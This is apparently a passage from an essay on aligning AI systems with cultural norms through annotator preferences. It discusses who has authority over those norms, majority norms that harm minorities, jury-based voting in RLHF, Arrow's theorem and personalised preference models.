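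Developers could train the model to also predict how people would vote after a debate. But the result may depend on who speaks and what they think to mention, so the model would predict many different results, and the residents would still have to decide which one counts. Those on the losing side could also fairly object that no debate took place, just as a defendant could object if a court convicted her on an accurate forecast of a jury's verdict.

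A culture's norms also change over time. Frazier and colleagues used only a comic's strips from 1995 onwards because the manners it showed had changed so much since 1940. Frequent retraining would keep a model up to date, but a widely used model may slow the changes it is supposed to follow. As Jiang and colleagues note, people tend to disapprove of an action when they think others generally avoid it. If every chatbot in Japan steered shoppers away from sets of four, they might conclude that the taboo on the number was stronger than it is. Their answers would then go into the next training set and confirm the old scores.

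The model also needs a list of the people whose verdicts count. Suppose that 48% of a district's 900 residents want to keep an old festival rule, as do 75% of 200 former residents who return for the festival every year. Support for the rule is 48% without the former residents and 53% with them. The model can predict whether each of the 1,100 people thinks former residents should have a say, but someone must still decide whether to count the former residents' opinions on that question. Further predictions would raise the same problem. The district needs a membership rule that people accept, and someone to settle disputes about it.

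The model lacks authority in these cases, but not every use requires it. A visitor who wonders whether her hosts would mind four plates needs only a correct prediction, which she is free to ignore. The hospital's decision binds people who disagree with it, so they need a way to challenge it and to hold someone responsible.

### From preferences to norms

A developer might reply that the model needs no authority of its own because it only passes on what the culture has already said. Set out in full, this argument has four premises:

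1. An annotator's label shows which output she prefers.
2. What most members of a culture prefer is the norm there.
3. The same norm applies wherever people in that culture use the AI system.
4. An AI system should follow the norms of the culture it serves.

If all four are true, the system should follow a model that predicts most members' labels. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt the first three.

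Annotators usually judge something narrower than what they prefer, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this judging "goodness-of-a-kind". An annotator can mark an answer as the more helpful of two without wanting anyone to act on it. In one way this helps the developer, because the annotator is applying a standard instead of reporting what she likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF mostly teaches models standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, although developers describe it as learning preferences.

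But the developer chose those standards, and annotators may have had to guess what they meant. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, quote the developers of one influential project, who mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The resulting labels combine the developer's words with the workers' own interpretations of them, and nobody asked the workers what their culture expects.

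Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the second premise by imagining a survey that asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, which is good evidence of what they would enjoy but does not show that they think copying the stories is acceptable. The writers may also have a claim against the copying that holds however many users would enjoy it.

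Norms also shape preferences. A woman who grew up where girls rarely went to university may say that she never wanted to go. A developer who counts her answer as support for the norm is relying on an attitude that the norm produced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argue that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them.

The third premise does not account for how norms depend on who is acting and where. A daughter in Osaka may tell her father that he drinks too much, but a hotel's booking chatbot probably should not. Annotators who approve of the daughter's remark have not judged whether the chatbot may say the same thing. Giving the reward model the user's nationality would not distinguish the two cases, because both norms are Japanese. The model would also need the system's role as an input. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude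 that developers should align each AI system with standards suited to its role, so that a self-driving car follows the rules of the road and an assistant avoids harmful language.

A developer can answer much of this criticism by asking annotators a better question, such as "Would people here accept this remark from a hotel's chatbot?" The labels would then record what annotators believe the norm is for a particular role. This answers the first three premises but not the fourth, because people can correctly report an unjust norm.

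### When the majority's norm harms a minority

Talat and colleagues point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. Suppose a landlord there asks a chatbot whether to turn away a Roma family, and 70% of local annotators prefer the answer "yes". A reward model that predicts local opinion perfectly will score that answer higher.

A moral relativist who thinks right and wrong are whatever a culture accepts would have to call the answer right in that place. She would also have to say that local campaigners against discrimination are wrong until they win over the majority. This is hard to accept, since it means the first opponents of slavery were wrong too. It is unclear which culture she should consult, because the Roma family lives in the same town and has its own norms.

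However, many people who want AI systems to follow local norms are not relativists. They may believe that some norms are unjust but that foreign developers are badly placed to identify them or have no right to correct them. So rejecting relativism does not settle what the chatbot should do.

One option is a universal minimum that no local majority can override. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 statements of rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3% overall, but 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class. The overall rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people "should have" each right, so some of the original errors may have been descriptions of how the world is rather than opinions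 about how it should be.

The team then collected extra labels on subjects such as race and gender, which cut the errors from 1.3% to 0.7%. Crowdworkers also supplied these labels, so the declaration tested the model but did not directly constrain it. In the 2025 paper, the team also describes a hybrid that checks Delphi's predictions against written principles such as "do not kill" and looks for the most consistent verdict. This is meant to catch mistakes such as Delphi's prediction that genocide is okay if it creates jobs.

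Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts the declaration, which excludes the opinion of anyone who supports slavery. This is a weak objection, since a minimum that every majority already accepted would protect nobody. A bigger problem is that a minimum leaves so much open. It would rule out discriminatory advice from the landlord's chatbot, but people who accept the same rights still disagree about where free speech ends and unlawful insult begins. The wide agreement across societies that cooperation is good also leaves much open.

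Developers could also defer to communities. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues warn that RLHF may reduce hate speech in Western settings but work less well in places with fewer resources, and that promoting it as a universal solution could crowd out alternatives based in local cultures. Local people also know which words are hurtful, as the tests of culturally specific harm showed. But a developer who asks a community for its norms usually hears from whoever has the power to answer. In the landlord's case, deferring to the town would mean deferring to the people who want to exclude the family.

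Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom a harm would affect most, for example by choosing them as annotators. This is fairer to them, and they tend to know more about the harm. When people seriously disagree, a developer could even follow whoever objects most strongly. That rule would protect the Roma family only if their objection were the strongest. A neighbour who hates them might object to their presence just as strongly, so the developer must still decide which objections deserve weight.

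Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour negotiation, in which the people a system affects agree on standards for it that nobody could reasonably reject. If people cannot agree and their systems hardly affect others, each group can have its own. Negotiating standards requires less agreement than ranking every possible outcome. But a despised minority has little bargaining power. The reasonable-rejection condition is meant to protect it, though someone must decide what is reasonable, and that decision may need a universal minimum after all.

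Real negotiations are also slow, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes use standards that people would agree on if they negotiated. If a model predicts that agreement, it raises the same problem as the Osaka example, because the people bound by the agreement had no chance to argue about it.

### Giving people a vote

Conitzer and colleagues offer a more detailed procedure. In their version of RLHF, a jury rather than a single annotator ranks each set of answers. An explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. The developer could choose a jury that resembles the whole population, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies.

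The resulting scores may not be more accurate, but they have a better claim to authority than scores from ordinary pooled training, which applies a Borda count that nobody chose. People who are outvoted can find out who voted and what the voting rule was, and can argue for changing either.

In a cheaper variant, a model learns to predict how people with particular characteristics would rate an answer, and a formula combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample. This makes explicit how the ratings are combined, but no one in the sample has voted. The method's authority would depend on whether the people it simulates had agreed to its use.

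Real votes have problems too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. The conditions are that the rule works for any set of rankings, always produces a consistent order, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only how people rank those two. In practice, designers drop the last condition, which leaves many possible rules and no neutral way to choose among them.

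Voters may also misreport their views. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people rating a response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, which would make the average 5, but she can lower the average to 4 by giving it a 0. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. However, the median disadvantages minorities because it doesn't reflect how strongly they feel. It would still be 6 if the response deeply insulted her.

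A more basic objection is that a fair vote can have an unjust result. A representative jury in the landlord's town might well vote to turn the Roma family away, and everyone could see exactly how it reached that decision. Most democracies deal with this by protecting some rights from an ordinary majority, and a vote on AI behaviour would need similar limits. Someone must also decide who can vote before a vote is held. Conitzer and colleagues start by assuming a population of stakeholders, some of whom, such as small children, would need others to represent them.

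Groups that keep losing could have their own AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and come into conflict with each other. They are also impossible for some purposes, such as when a government needs one system for all its citizens.

### Learning each person's preferences instead

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, takes the division much further, down to the individual. She argues that pooled training serves an average user who does not exist. People in the minority on some preference get answers that suit them badly, and the problem grows as more preferences come into play. If 60% of people side with the majority on each of three unrelated matters, only about 22% side with it on all three, and a model that follows every majority fully suits only them.

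Personal models also avoid part of the problem of authority because each user speaks only for herself. Nobody has to decide whether she counts as Japanese or whether most Japanese people share her view.

The usual objections to personal models are that they could trap people in their current opinions or learn to manipulate them. Gârbacea takes both objections seriously and proposes that users should be able to inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and that the system should still expose them to other views. She adds that pooled models influence people too, citing research in which the number of neutral essays on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of language models.

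Norms are harder to fit into Gârbacea's proposal, because they are about what people owe each other. She would let users personalise matters that mainly affect themselves, such as tone and length, but keep facts and protection from harm the same for everyone. She would also allow personalisation, with safeguards, on subjects that are sensitive or involve values.

The taboo on the number four does not fit this scheme well. It affects other people, so the user's own taste should not decide whether the chatbot observes it, but not every culture shares it either. When a woman in Osaka who likes sets of four asks what to give as a housewarming present, the answer should take into account what her hosts would think, and a model of her own preferences cannot provide that information.
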